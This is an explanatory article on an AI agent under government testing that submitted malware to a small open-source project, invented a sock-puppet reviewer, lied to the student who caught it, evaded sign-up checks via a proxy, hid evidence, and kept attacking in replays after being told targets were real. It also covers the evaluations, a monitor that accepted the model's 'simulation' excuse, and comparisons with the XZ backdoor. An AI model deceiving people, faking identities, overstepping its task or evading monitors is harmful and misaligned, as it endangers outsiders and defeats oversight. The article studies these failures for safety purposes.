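According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's report, the agent planned to wait until a few minutes after its own rebuttal, so that the comment "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". Afterwards miraholt31 thanked Brandt "for the independent verification".

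AISI wrote the summary, so the agent's original reasoning may have been worded differently, but it is still unusually direct evidence. People who investigate sock puppets usually have to infer from timing, writing style or network addresses that one person is behind two accounts. Here the agent set out in advance how it would make the comments look unconnected, then publicly called the second one independent. This leaves little doubt that it meant to mislead its readers about who Brandt was, though it doesn't settle whether the agent believed those readers were real people.

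The agent also used the thank-you message, which it was really sending to itself, to present the author and the reviewer to the maintainer as two unconnected people who disagreed with Demir.

The timing was less convincing than the agent seems to have thought. It would have been quite a coincidence for one of myNetwork's few users to turn up within minutes, read the code and settle the dispute in the author's favour. It could have happened, because GitHub emails a project's followers when someone comments, so real comments also tend to arrive in bunches. But a delay of several hours would have looked more natural. The agent may have been short of time, or it may have misjudged how quiet the project was.

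Both accounts were also at most a few days old when the agent used them to comment, because it created them during its run and all of AISI's runs took place between 25 and 28 July. A maintainer who opened Brandt's profile would presumably have found very little. This would only have been a reason for caution, since many real users also have empty profiles, especially those who only download software.

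Creating the accounts took some effort because GitHub checks new sign-ups for bots. The Hacker News reported that the agent first tried to register through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, but failed the CAPTCHA. It then switched to a proxy, a server that passes traffic on under its own address, and GitHub did not show it a CAPTCHA. Once the agent had found that route, creating another persona would have taken very little effort. The Tor traffic alerted AISI.

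### Why a second account is persuasive

An illustrative calculation shows what the agent stood to gain from Brandt. Suppose a maintainer who has read Demir's warning and the author's denial thinks the code is equally likely to be clean or malicious. A reviewer then says it is clean. Suppose also that an independent reviewer would correctly approve 90 per cent of clean code and mistakenly approve 20 per cent of malicious code.

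If 200 pull requests were in this position, 100 clean and 100 malicious, the reviewer would approve 90 of the clean ones and 20 of the malicious ones. Malicious pull requests would then make up 20 of the 110 approved, or about 18 per cent, so one honest comment lowers the maintainer's estimate of the chance that the pull request is malicious from 50 per cent to about 18 per cent.

Now suppose the code's author runs the reviewer's account and approves all 200 pull requests to get them merged. Half of the approved pull requests are malicious, so the estimate should stay at 50 per cent. Even if the comment matches an honest reviewer's word for word, it carries no information, and neither does the author's own denial, because the author would have posted both whether or not the code was malicious.

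A sock puppet that passes as someone other than the author lowers the maintainer's estimate from 50 to 18 per cent. Each added account lowers it further, to about 5 per cent with two and about 1 per cent with three, if the maintainer takes the reviewers to be independent. (Even honest reviewers are rarely that independent, because a disguise that fools one may well fool the next.) If the author runs all of the accounts, the estimate should still be 50 per cent.

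A maintainer usually can't be sure whether a reviewer is honest or fake, but can allow for that when estimating the chance that a pull request is malicious. Suppose that half of malicious pull requests come with a fake reviewer and that clean ones never do. Of 100 malicious pull requests, 50 then get a fake approval and about 10 of the others are approved by honest mistake. That makes 60 approvals, against 90 for 100 clean pull requests, so an approval should lower the maintainer's estimate only from 50 to 40 per cent. If every malicious pull request came with a fake reviewer, an approval should raise the estimate slightly, to about 53 per cent.

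These numbers are all invented, and nobody knows what odds myNetwork's maintainer had in mind, but they point to a weakness in the agent's plan. One vouching comment could make the code look much safer. Even so, a maintainer who completely believed in Lena Brandt would have been left with a chance of nearly one in five that the code was malicious. That is far too high to merge a crash fix into a program that the maintainer was about to send to other people.

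To get further, the agent needed either to use more accounts or to get rid of the warning, which was the main reason to put the odds that the code was safe as low as 50 per cent. If Demir had apologised and withdrawn it, the maintainer would again have been judging what looked like an ordinary bug fix from a stranger, but now with a reviewer's approval. Demir came to doubt himself after reading the replies, so the agent may have been closer to succeeding with him than with the maintainer.

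The maintainer could also avoid the whole problem by reading the code. Opinions about a pull request matter most to someone who hasn't examined it, and a comment like Brandt's is dangerous because it makes examining the code seem unnecessary.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

Piergiorgio Ladisa, a researcher in software supply-chain security, told Reuters that hackers had tried at least once before to trick an open-source maintainer into accepting malicious code. The best-known case involved XZ Utils, a set of data-compression tools that comes with most versions of Linux.

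In late 2021 an account named Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements to XZ Utils. Over the following spring and summer, other accounts, including "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", complained on the project's mailing list that work was too slow and pressed the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to add someone new. Collin replied that this was an unpaid hobby project and that he had been struggling with his mental health. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, and by early 2023 Jia Tan could add code and publish releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a backdoor, a hidden way in, that could have let its owner run commands on a great many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed it at the end of March after investigating why logins on a test machine took half a second too long.

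The accounts that pressed Collin had almost no history elsewhere, and most people who have studied the case think they were fake. They made Jia Tan's interest look like the wishes of several unconnected users, which is roughly what Brandt was supposed to do for miraholt31. Both attackers also picked volunteers, who have no security team to ask and may feel they owe their users a quick answer. In both cases, somebody outside the project found the malware.

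The fake users in the XZ case had an easier job, however. They asked Collin to trust a person who had not yet done anything visibly wrong, and nobody was arguing against them. They made no claims about code that Collin could have checked. Brandt had to defend specific lines of code after someone had publicly called them malware.

The XZ operation took about two and a half years from the first contributions to its discovery, while the agent's entire run took 34.5 hours. This doesn't show that AI has made this kind of attack hundreds of times faster, because the XZ attack worked and the agent's failed. Jia Tan spent those years earning trust with real work, and no longer needed anyone else's approval by the time the malicious code arrived. The agent tried to gain trust with one working bug fix and a stranger's recommendation.

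Speed does make an attack cheaper. Someone had to keep up the Jia Tan identity for years to attack one project. Ladisa worried that autonomous agents could "dramatically increase the scale" of such attempts, and an attack that takes a day and a half of computer time can be worth repeating even if it fails on most projects. An agent could also carry out a slow attack if someone paid to keep it running for months, but nothing in the myNetwork run shows that Mythos 5 would be good at that.

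The two cases differ most in who was behind them. Nobody has publicly established who ran Jia Tan, but many researchers suspect a government because of the patience and skill involved, and whoever it was evidently wanted access to other people's servers. In the myNetwork case, government testers at AISI had started the agent, but nobody there wanted malware in myNetwork or had told the agent to invent a reviewer. The project's obscurity didn't protect it. A human attacker would have had little reason to spend days on a network scanner with a handful of users, but the agent picked it by mistake.

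### What the experts made of it

Five experts told Reuters that they found Demir's story particularly disturbing. One of them, Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting researcher in war studies at King's College London, said the agent had "crossed the line from autonomous hacking to interactive deception". Another, the security expert Maxie Reynolds, was struck by how strategically it had tried to trick Demir, and called the episode "the future of social-engineering attacks". Social engineering means getting into a system by manipulating people rather than machines.

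However, a student and a volunteer stopped the agent, even though it had two accounts, a working bug fix and three versions of its malware.

This does little to weaken Olejnik's point, which was about what the agent did, not how well it did it. "Interactive" is the right word because the agent read an objection, answered it, changed the code that had prompted the objection and produced a supporter, whereas a scam email is the same whoever receives it. AISI also considered this serious. Its technical report, which Gooding quoted, called this the first time AISI had seen "deception of this severity that was targeted at a real person, unprompted". The claim covers only what AISI has seen, but AISI's job is to test models for this sort of behaviour.

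The agent failed to convince people that its code was harmless, but it did convince Demir that he was arguing with a human. He learned otherwise only when AISI contacted him. Nobody has reported whether Brandt, the maintainer, saw through the account, believed it and refused anyway, or ignored it. The phrase "for security reasons" is consistent with all three.

The failure is more relevant to Reynolds's claim, which was a forecast. Several of the agent's mistakes would be easy to avoid. A more careful attacker could create its accounts a few months ahead, wait longer between comments and put the malware somewhere less visible, as the XZ attackers did. But one attempt against one project is almost no evidence of how often such an attack would work. The result might have been different on any project where nobody like Demir was reading. AISI wrote that in several of its cases the margin between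 failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

There is better evidence that agents will keep trying this than that they will succeed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of a newer OpenAI model, again with its cyber classifiers off, in which one AI system simulated the whole environment for another. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did, and some of its attacks included fake identities. By contrast, Constantin reported that Anthropic's newer models began the same attack far less often than Mythos 5 in replays of the July incident. Whether fake reviewers become common in such attacks will therefore depend partly on how developers train their models. No real maintainer took part in these simulations, so they can't show how many people an invented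 reviewer would fool.

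## How did Demir's part become public?

Demir's part became public on 20 August, a little over three weeks after the attack, when Reuters connected his experience with the anonymous incident that AISI had described in public. Demir had worked out that the code was malicious, without knowing that an AI had written it. On 28 July AISI found that one of its own agents had submitted the code. Demir therefore exposed the malware, but he learned about the AI only from AISI.

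### How AISI found its own agent

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* pointed out that this was odd because the agents already had legitimate internet access. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and quickly found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had declared a security incident, ended every run and isolated the machines. It also suspended access across the organisation to Mythos 5, Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SC Media.

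Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading. Gooding put the total at 212,840 messages, about 1,700 per run.

AISI reacted within an hour of finding out, but the agent had been active for much longer. WorkOS's *An agent invented a reviewer to get its pull request merged* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells sign-up security, put the discovery days after the Tor attempt and said the 34.5-hour run had already finished. That fits Digital Health Insights' report that the agent stopped at its token limit. If both are right, AISI's shutdown ended other runs, but the agent that argued with Demir had already stopped.

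Demir's warning almost certainly came before the alert. AISI's diagram shows it within the 34.5-hour run, and the agent still had time afterwards to deny the accusation and bring in its second account.

However, no source shows that the warning led to the alert. AISI wrote that it had identified the behaviour "through our own procedures", and described moving from the Tor traffic to the agent's activity and then to GitHub. Nobody has reported that Demir contacted AISI, and he had no reason to, since he thought he had caught a human hacker.

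Demir's warning could have led indirectly to the agent's discovery. The agent exposed itself by using Tor when it tried to register GitHub accounts. If it was trying to create the Lena Brandt account in response to Demir, his warning would have prompted that traffic. But Constantin described the use of Tor before the pull request, which suggests that the agent was still setting up its first account.

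### Telling the people affected

AISI notified GitHub before publishing anything. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service. The two organisations worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had interacted with. SC Media listed Demir, the maintainer, Anthropic and OpenAI among those AISI contacted.

The published accounts do not give the date of AISI's message to Demir. Sellers wrote in *An American student just outed a rogue UK government AI attack* that it came "only weeks later" and that Demir had spent most of a month thinking he had caught an ordinary scammer. Most of a month is probably too long, because the pull request dates from the last week of July and SC Media's list seems to come from the technical report of 4 August. If so, AISI had reached him within about ten days of the pull request.

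GitHub told Reuters that it had suspended the fake personas under its policies on deceptive behaviour and hacking. Reuters did not say when GitHub suspended them. A summary of AISI's report by the law firm Lowenstein mentioned only one suspended account. That may be a different account, because GitHub also suspended one that Mythos 5 had used in another run. Gooding reported that the agent appealed against that suspension while posing as a human.

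The clean-up may also have removed the argument and Demir's warning from GitHub's public pages. That would explain why Reuters worked from archived messages.

### What AISI left out on 4 August

AISI replaced names with labels in its technical report. Demir became PERSON_C, and the agent's two accounts became AGENT_GITHUB_A and AGENT_GITHUB_B.

AISI also changed at least some of the wording. According to WorkOS, AISI's staff rewrote Brandt's comment to match the original in subject, length and tone without repeating it. If they did the same to the rest of the thread, that explains why Demir's warning reads differently in AISI's diagram than in the messages Reuters saw. The agent's denial in the diagram would then be a paraphrase too. AISI probably did this to stop people from finding the thread by searching for a quoted sentence.

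These measures hid Demir's identity, but the blog post also obscured what he had done. AISI wrote that "a human maintainer caught and refused to approve the malicious code". Elsewhere it mentioned that someone had publicly challenged the pull request, without saying who. Much further down, it said that "a member of the public" had opened suspicious code in an isolated environment. Readers could not tell that the challenger and the member of the public were the same person, or that he had warned the maintainer before the refusal.

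The maintainer deserves credit for refusing the code, since nobody else could decide whether to merge it. But the evidence suggests that Demir caught the malware. Nothing published shows that the maintainer had noticed it before Demir pointed it out.

The technical report was clearer about his role. According to Gooding's summary, a GitHub user recognised malicious instructions in a related issue, tested the code in a Docker container (a common kind of sandbox) and warned the maintainer. The agent could briefly run commands inside the container, but it did not escape or obtain any credentials.

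This summary also suggests that Demir ran the script from the myPhotos issue and saw it act before he warned the maintainer. SC Media put the test after the agent's replies, but Gooding's order is more likely to be right because it agrees with AISI's diagram and does not depend on combining the report with a later interview.

Journalists who read the technical report could therefore see that an outsider had raised the alarm. On 5 August The Hacker News credited "a bystander" and wrote that a human had stopped the attack by reading the changes and speaking up in public. It did not have the bystander's name or his side of the story.

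### How Reuters identified Demir

Reuters covered AISI's disclosure on 4 August, in a story now listed under *Incident 1633* in the AI Incident Database. Sixteen days later, it published the names of Demir and the project. It did not explain how it found him.

Reuters checked Demir's account against emails and the archived GitHub messages, but did not say who had sent the emails. They could have been GitHub's automatic notifications, which would help confirm what people wrote in the thread, or messages from AISI, which would help confirm that its agent was involved.

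The other parties told Reuters very little:

- AISI referred Reuters to its report and declined to comment further.
- Anthropic did not respond.
- GitHub confirmed the suspensions by email.
- Reuters could not reach the maintainer.

AISI did not confirm in the story that Demir was PERSON_C, but the evidence that he was is very strong. The archived thread contains the same public warning, denial and second account as AISI's diagram, and Demir said AISI had told him he had been dealing with its agent.

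Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October. In its post that day, AISI still referred to the target only as "a software maintainer". Järviniemi and colleagues also kept names out of the excerpts in their paper, although Reuters had named Demir and the project two months earlier.

### Was AISI right to withhold the names?

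AISI had good reasons to leave the names out. The maintainer was a volunteer whom an AI agent had just attacked, and publicity could have attracted other attackers, who would have learned which project to look at and that its owner used AI coding tools. Warning about malware on a small project's page did not mean that Demir had agreed to appear in international news. AISI may also have wanted to protect its test, since anyone who knew which project the agent had found could try to guess the search term that led to it. Järviniemi and colleagues removed the range's codename as well as people's names.

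AISI was investigating its own mistake, and outsiders could not compare its account with the original thread. Reuters provided an independent check on that account. Demir also knew things that AISI's logs could not have recorded, such as his doubts about his accusation and his belief that he was arguing with a person.

Some independent checking is possible without naming anyone, because AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for review. Even within AISI and Anthropic, only a few researchers could analyse the unredacted versions. But METR would have to ask Demir what he was thinking, because it can't learn that from the transcripts.

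AISI was right to withhold the names, but it should have described Demir's role properly. It could have written that a GitHub user unconnected with the project had found the malware, tested suspicious code and warned the maintainer. That would not have identified him, and the technical report already contained most of these details.

Reuters had a strong case for naming Demir, who had agreed to an interview, but a weaker one for naming myNetwork. Nobody had merged the malware, so users did not need the project's name to protect themselves. Naming the project also pointed readers to a maintainer whom Reuters had not managed to reach, and SC Media then published the maintainer's GitHub username. On balance the name was still worth publishing, because it let readers check the public discussion themselves instead of having to trust AISI or Reuters.

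### Errors in later coverage

AISI's documents of 4 August did not name Demir. Reuters reported his age and his search for internships. CybersecAsia's *AI agents’ malicious supply-chain attack foiled by computer science student* (2026) mistakenly attributed the story of the 24-year-old student to AISI's documents, giving the impression that AISI had publicly credited him from the start.

Other errors concern the AI itself. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) counted the AISI case among three major incidents of agents "evading containment" in their sandboxes. AISI had written on 4 August that this was "not a case of a model escaping its secure test environment", because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

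The confusion is understandable because OpenAI's agents did break out of a sandbox in the Hugging Face attack, and journalists often covered the incidents together. For example, the AI Incident Database's page for the AISI case includes a Washington Post article headlined "AI models are breaking out of their cages". The article opens with an incident at OpenAI, so the headline may be accurate about the case it mainly describes.

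The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an AI incidents monitor whose entry *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* wrongly describes the AI as "developed by a British government lab". Anthropic developed Mythos 5, and AISI tested it. The page labels the text as AI-generated. The error may come from the second sentence of the Reuters story, which called the agent "unleashed by a British government lab". Sellers' headline, which refers to a "rogue UK government AI attack", could cause the same misunderstanding, though the article explains that a frontier lab built the agent.

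AISI set the agent's task and the conditions it worked under. The AI Incident Database lists Anthropic among the developers and AISI among the organisations that deployed the system.

Several writers also suggested that more than one agent had argued with Demir. Willison described "a second agent pretending to have reviewed the code", and SC Media wrote that the users arguing with him were "AI agents". But AISI's technical report describes one agent that created a second account. The report's diagram may have caused some of the confusion, since its labels AGENT_GITHUB_A and AGENT_GITHUB_B look like the names of two agents.

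The difference matters because two agents would have had to cooperate to deceive him, whereas one agent only had to switch accounts. Agents did cooperate in other parts of AISI's test, but there is no evidence that they did so in the argument with Demir.

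## Did the agent know it was deceiving real people?

In August AISI wrote that it was unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario, and that its analysis so far gave "a mixed picture". During the run the agent called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggests that it thought the test's designers had invented them.

The agent almost certainly knew its statements were false, as its plan for Lena Brandt's comment showed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it also passed off the problems in its code as an "honest mistake" while trying to put the malware back. It is less clear whether the agent thought a real person would read these lies.

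The agent's actions don't show whether it knew it was deceiving a real person. An agent that believed the exercise's designers had put a simulated maintainer on GitHub would use the same fake accounts and emails as one that knew the maintainer was real. The agent could have known that GitHub was real, since AISI had given it internet access, and still thought the maintainer's account was part of the exercise.

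### The two October analyses

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. Järviniemi and colleagues, working at AISI, concentrated on the myNetwork run and then tested several models in similar situations. Anthropic studied the transcript of that run in detail, along with those of the other eight runs in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test. (A transcript is the full record of what a model wrote, did and received in reply.)

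The agent's behaviour towards myNetwork was somewhat consistent with its behaviour in the other eight transcripts. XenoSpectrum reported that in six of them Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. In five, it expected an AI system to review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer. It also published a fake payment page to spread malware and tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account.

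Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" and the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI's definition of alignment includes respecting the limits a model has been given.

"A serious failure of alignment" is a fair description, even though Anthropic could have blamed the test. AISI had switched off the classifiers and opened the internet connection, which left the model's own training as the main protection for people outside the test, and that training failed. The model therefore fell short of the standard Anthropic set in its review of other incidents in September, where it wrote that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers of defence fail.

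The two organisations shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. Both also stood to gain from blaming the model. Doing so draws attention away from AISI's mistakes, and Anthropic had newer models that it could present as better behaved. Anthropic's criticism of Mythos 5 is more credible because it went against the company's interest.

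### How AISI replayed the attack

AISI started its replays just before the agent submitted its malicious code, using a saved summary of the run. Agents on long tasks regularly condense their work into such summaries because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Editing the summary let the researchers change what Mythos 5 knew without rewriting the whole run. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications about the maintainer and the attack. Then they questioned Mythos 5 or let it continue for up to 50 turns.

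The clarifications were blunt. According to one, the project's match with the range's theme was a coincidence. According to others, the developers were not authorised targets and the attack would have consequences for real people. Nothing in the range used the project's releases, according to another, so getting the code merged would not lead to the flag.

After about four clarifications, on average, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its behaviour did not change. The researchers ran 25 replays with all 16 clarifications, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one. (They counted preparing an attack as continuing it.)

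This is the best evidence in either analysis that Mythos 5 did not make an honest mistake. If it had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was fictional, it should have attacked less often once it had enough information to recognise a real person. It could state the right conclusion when asked and then fail to act on it.

The researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary. In it, they repeated that the developers were real outsiders and told the model to undo anything it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3 and 31 per cent, but it is clearly far below the rate without that section. Mythos 5 largely obeyed the direct order, whereas the same facts without the order had no visible effect.

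Constantin's article opens by reporting that Mythos 5 kept attacking a real project after it was told its targets were real. Readers could take this to mean that somebody told the agent this in July. In AISI's study, the agent was told this only in the replays, which involved no real project.

### What the replays leave open

The edited summaries still listed the pull request among the agent's next steps, in a plan that appeared to be its own, but they also included notes explaining why the plan was harmful and useless. A model might rely on its earlier decisions and follow the plan without weighing the notes. An agent that learned the same facts by itself before making a plan might behave better.

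The replays also show what Mythos 5 tends to do from a given point, not what happened inside the model in July. The original summary contained the words "persona" and "sim", so the agent could have later mistaken its own early guess for an established fact. That would make its belief in July more understandable, but it would not explain the attacks in the replays, because the researchers had removed those words.

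Järviniemi and colleagues checked Mythos 5's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and found that it considered whether the replays were simulated in only 9 per cent of them. A model does not always write down everything that influences it, but this finding makes it a much weaker objection that Mythos 5 attacked because it knew nobody could get hurt.

The evidence about Demir has a bigger gap, because the replays start before his warning and the researchers' questions were about the maintainer. Neither provides direct evidence of what the agent thought about the student arguing with it. The closest is an excerpt from a replay in which Mythos 5 considered planting instructions in a GitHub discussion. It reasoned that the discussion was "presumably staged", but noted that another user in it was real. The researchers removed that user's name. One of their clarifications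 also described an outside user as real, so Mythos 5 may not have worked this out by itself.

If the agent reasoned similarly in July, it could have believed that the maintainer was part of the exercise but that Demir was a real bystander. That would make its replies to him worse, because it would have been lying to someone it knew was real. Nothing published shows that it reasoned this way.

### Mistake, inattention or excuse?

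Mythos 5 gave many bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. Besides the CLAUDE.md file and the DNS lookups, it cited the 2026 date in 12 per cent of its answers, although Anthropic released the model that year. In a few answers, it took the fact that different websites agreed about dates as a sign of a well-made simulation, although websites on the real internet would also agree.

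Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such invalid arguments. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they compared, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers took this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which a model favours the conclusion that lets it continue its task.

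The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems, because even an honestly confused model would give invalid reasons that mostly point one way. The maintainer was real, so a model arguing for that conclusion had good evidence and little need for bad arguments, while one arguing against it had almost nothing but bad arguments.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers took the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications and asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each turn. The longer it had spent on the attack, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task. It had not learned anything to justify the change. Another model, Opus 5, assessed what Mythos 5 had seen and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, no evidence in 6, and evidence for a link in 1. An honestly confused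 agent should have become less confused, or at least no more so. Opus 5 is fallible, but several of its judgments could be wrong and the evidence would still mostly point against a link.

The agent may also have failed to think about harm because it was busy with a hacking task, whereas a direct question would have prompted it to. In the replays, only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. But inattention is a poor excuse when the summary in the model's context states the harm outright.

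The agent's answers to direct questions are also imperfect evidence of what it believed, because what it says about a target depends partly on who it thinks will see the answer. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 more readily admitted possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

The July transcript also contains summaries of the agent's reasoning, which include a refusal to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues think the refusal probably came from the model that wrote the summaries, not from Mythos 5. They found similar text in 15 to 45 per cent of summarised replays, depending on the model.

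The evidence best fits an agent that had enough information to doubt its story about "personas" and could have worked out that the story was wrong, but whose behaviour depended very little on whether the story was true. It remains uncertain whether the agent consciously knew in July that the maintainer was real, if "consciously" applies to it at all.

### Do newer models do the same?

AISI also ran its 100 simulated hacking challenges on six models besides Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This table shows the share of attempts in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider.

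| Model | Developer | Attempts | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Two of the rates may be misleading. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 attempts, so it might otherwise have attacked more often. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89 per cent of its attempts that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

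When Mythos 5 did not attack, it mostly gave practical reasons, such as being unable to create a GitHub account, so the 40 per cent of attempts in which it delivered nothing do not measure its restraint. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did not attack, they mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

Anthropic's newer models also began the attack less often in its replays of the July incident, which is consistent with the table. XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic attributes the improvement at least partly to better alignment training, but AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 2 per cent of its attempts at AISI's challenges, and the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. If the newer models behave well only when they suspect a test, the improvement would do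 little to protect people like myNetwork's maintainer.

The newer models also did much worse when the attack was already under way. In AISI's replays, which start with the agent about to submit its code, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 all frequently continued, even in situations where they answered that a real person would be harmed. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Opus 5.5 never continued. Some of this gap comes from the replays' looser definition of an attack. But XenoSpectrum also reported that recognising harm early made attacks less likely, and that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. A low rate of starting attacks may therefore be weak evidence that a model will abandon one.

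### Anthropic's other incidents

In September Anthropic reviewed four other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. In each case the instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Mythos 5 was responsible for the incident that worried Anthropic most. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic replayed the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more readily but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

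Anthropic also showed individual results from that run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the history. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. This suggests that the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less reliably in the middle of the task.

Other models made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It attacked much less often in replays that included hints that it had no permission. An internal research model convinced itself that it was on a copy of the entire internet and stopped when it realised its mistake. In most replays, however, it kept going. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

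The agent that attacked myNetwork had less excuse than any of these, since nobody had told it that it was offline. It also hid evidence of its actions, which Anthropic had not found in the four earlier cases. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic nevertheless rated the attack about as serious as the PyPI incident, partly because the agent had first tried permitted methods. Unlike the myNetwork attack, the PyPI attack also reached real systems.

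In July Anthropic reported that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that claim in September, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims" about belief based only on what Claude said. The same caution applies to the word "personas" in the myNetwork run.

The September review also reported that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Anthropic measured these widely repeated figures in a simulated exercise modelled on the PyPI incident, with no solution inside the permitted scope. They do not come from replays of the myNetwork attack, although eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* gave them shortly after describing AISI's test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored about 1 per cent or less in AISI's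 challenges, so the newer models' results depend heavily on the test.

### Why did it behave this way?

Simon Willison thought the set-up made attacks on real targets unsurprising, which is a valid warning to testers. AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and the agent could not have reached Demir or the maintainer without those choices.

But permission to use the internet didn't entitle the agent to deceive people there. A company that hires someone to test its network expects them to look things up online, but not to invent a German engineer and lie to a stranger. AISI never told the agent to deceive anyone, and when asked in the replays, Mythos 5 usually recognised that the attack was out of scope.

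The settings also cannot explain the differences between models. Five other models had the same freedom in July and did nothing unsanctioned in 44 runs. At Mythos 5's rate, about nine of those runs would have included unsanctioned actions. Some of the five may have been less capable, but in AISI's later challenges, again without classifiers, rates among strong models ranged from 0 to 60 per cent.

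The near-impossible task partly explains the misbehavior, but AISI found that agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions. In the replays, Mythos 5 also continued the attack when told in its summary that it would not lead to the flag. Being stuck may explain why the agent looked for another approach, but not why it continued with one that would not work.

The lack of an instruction against deceiving people probably mattered more than AISI's critics and defenders tend to assume. The "DO NOT ATTACK" section cut attacks from 25 in 25 replays to 3 in 25, and a similar rule in July might well have protected myNetwork. But it would not have been completely reliable. XenoSpectrum reported that in 7 of 10 Mythos 5 runs with the faulty instructions, the model tried to attack the route they prohibited. Ignoring a rule about a simulated machine is much less serious than harming a person,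 and the rule was a mistake, but the agent could not be sure of that.

This leaves the two faults that Anthropic had already named in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. If beliefs biased by motivated reasoning were driving the attack, correcting them should have stopped it. If the model was willing to do harm to finish its task, correcting its beliefs should have changed what it said but not what it did, which is much closer to what happened. The willingness to do harm therefore seems to be the deeper problem, and the talk of simulations seems to have been largely an excuse.

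Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It found that the monitor would have missed the PyPI attack because it accepted Mythos 5's excuse that everything was simulated.

The source of either fault is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, even when they did so by believing something convenient and false. They had no access to the training data and called their evidence indirect. Anthropic, which had access, found examples of biased reasoning during training, but they did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the simplest version of AISI's theory. More alignment training reduced the bias in Anthropic's tests, though the company found no single root cause.

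## What stopped the attack, and what has changed since?

The malware stayed out of myNetwork because Demir warned about it and the maintainer refused it. The safeguards that should have stopped it earlier failed, came too late or did not exist. AISI and Anthropic have since changed how they run tests like this one, but in a small project, catching malware still depends mostly on whoever reads the code.

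### Which barriers held?

Mythos 5's training did not stop the attack. In AISI's replays, the model kept attacking even when it could state, if asked, that the attack would harm a real person.

AISI's sandbox kept the agent out of the institute's other systems, as intended, but nothing on AISI's network was there to protect people on the internet. A short list of approved sites might not have been enough, because AISI would probably have approved GitHub, which hosts many hacking tools. The agents needed to be able to download from GitHub but not open accounts or post there. A simpler solution is to copy the tools onto a server inside the range beforehand, so that the agents need no outside connection. This makes the test less realistic, because an agent can use only the tools its testers thought of.

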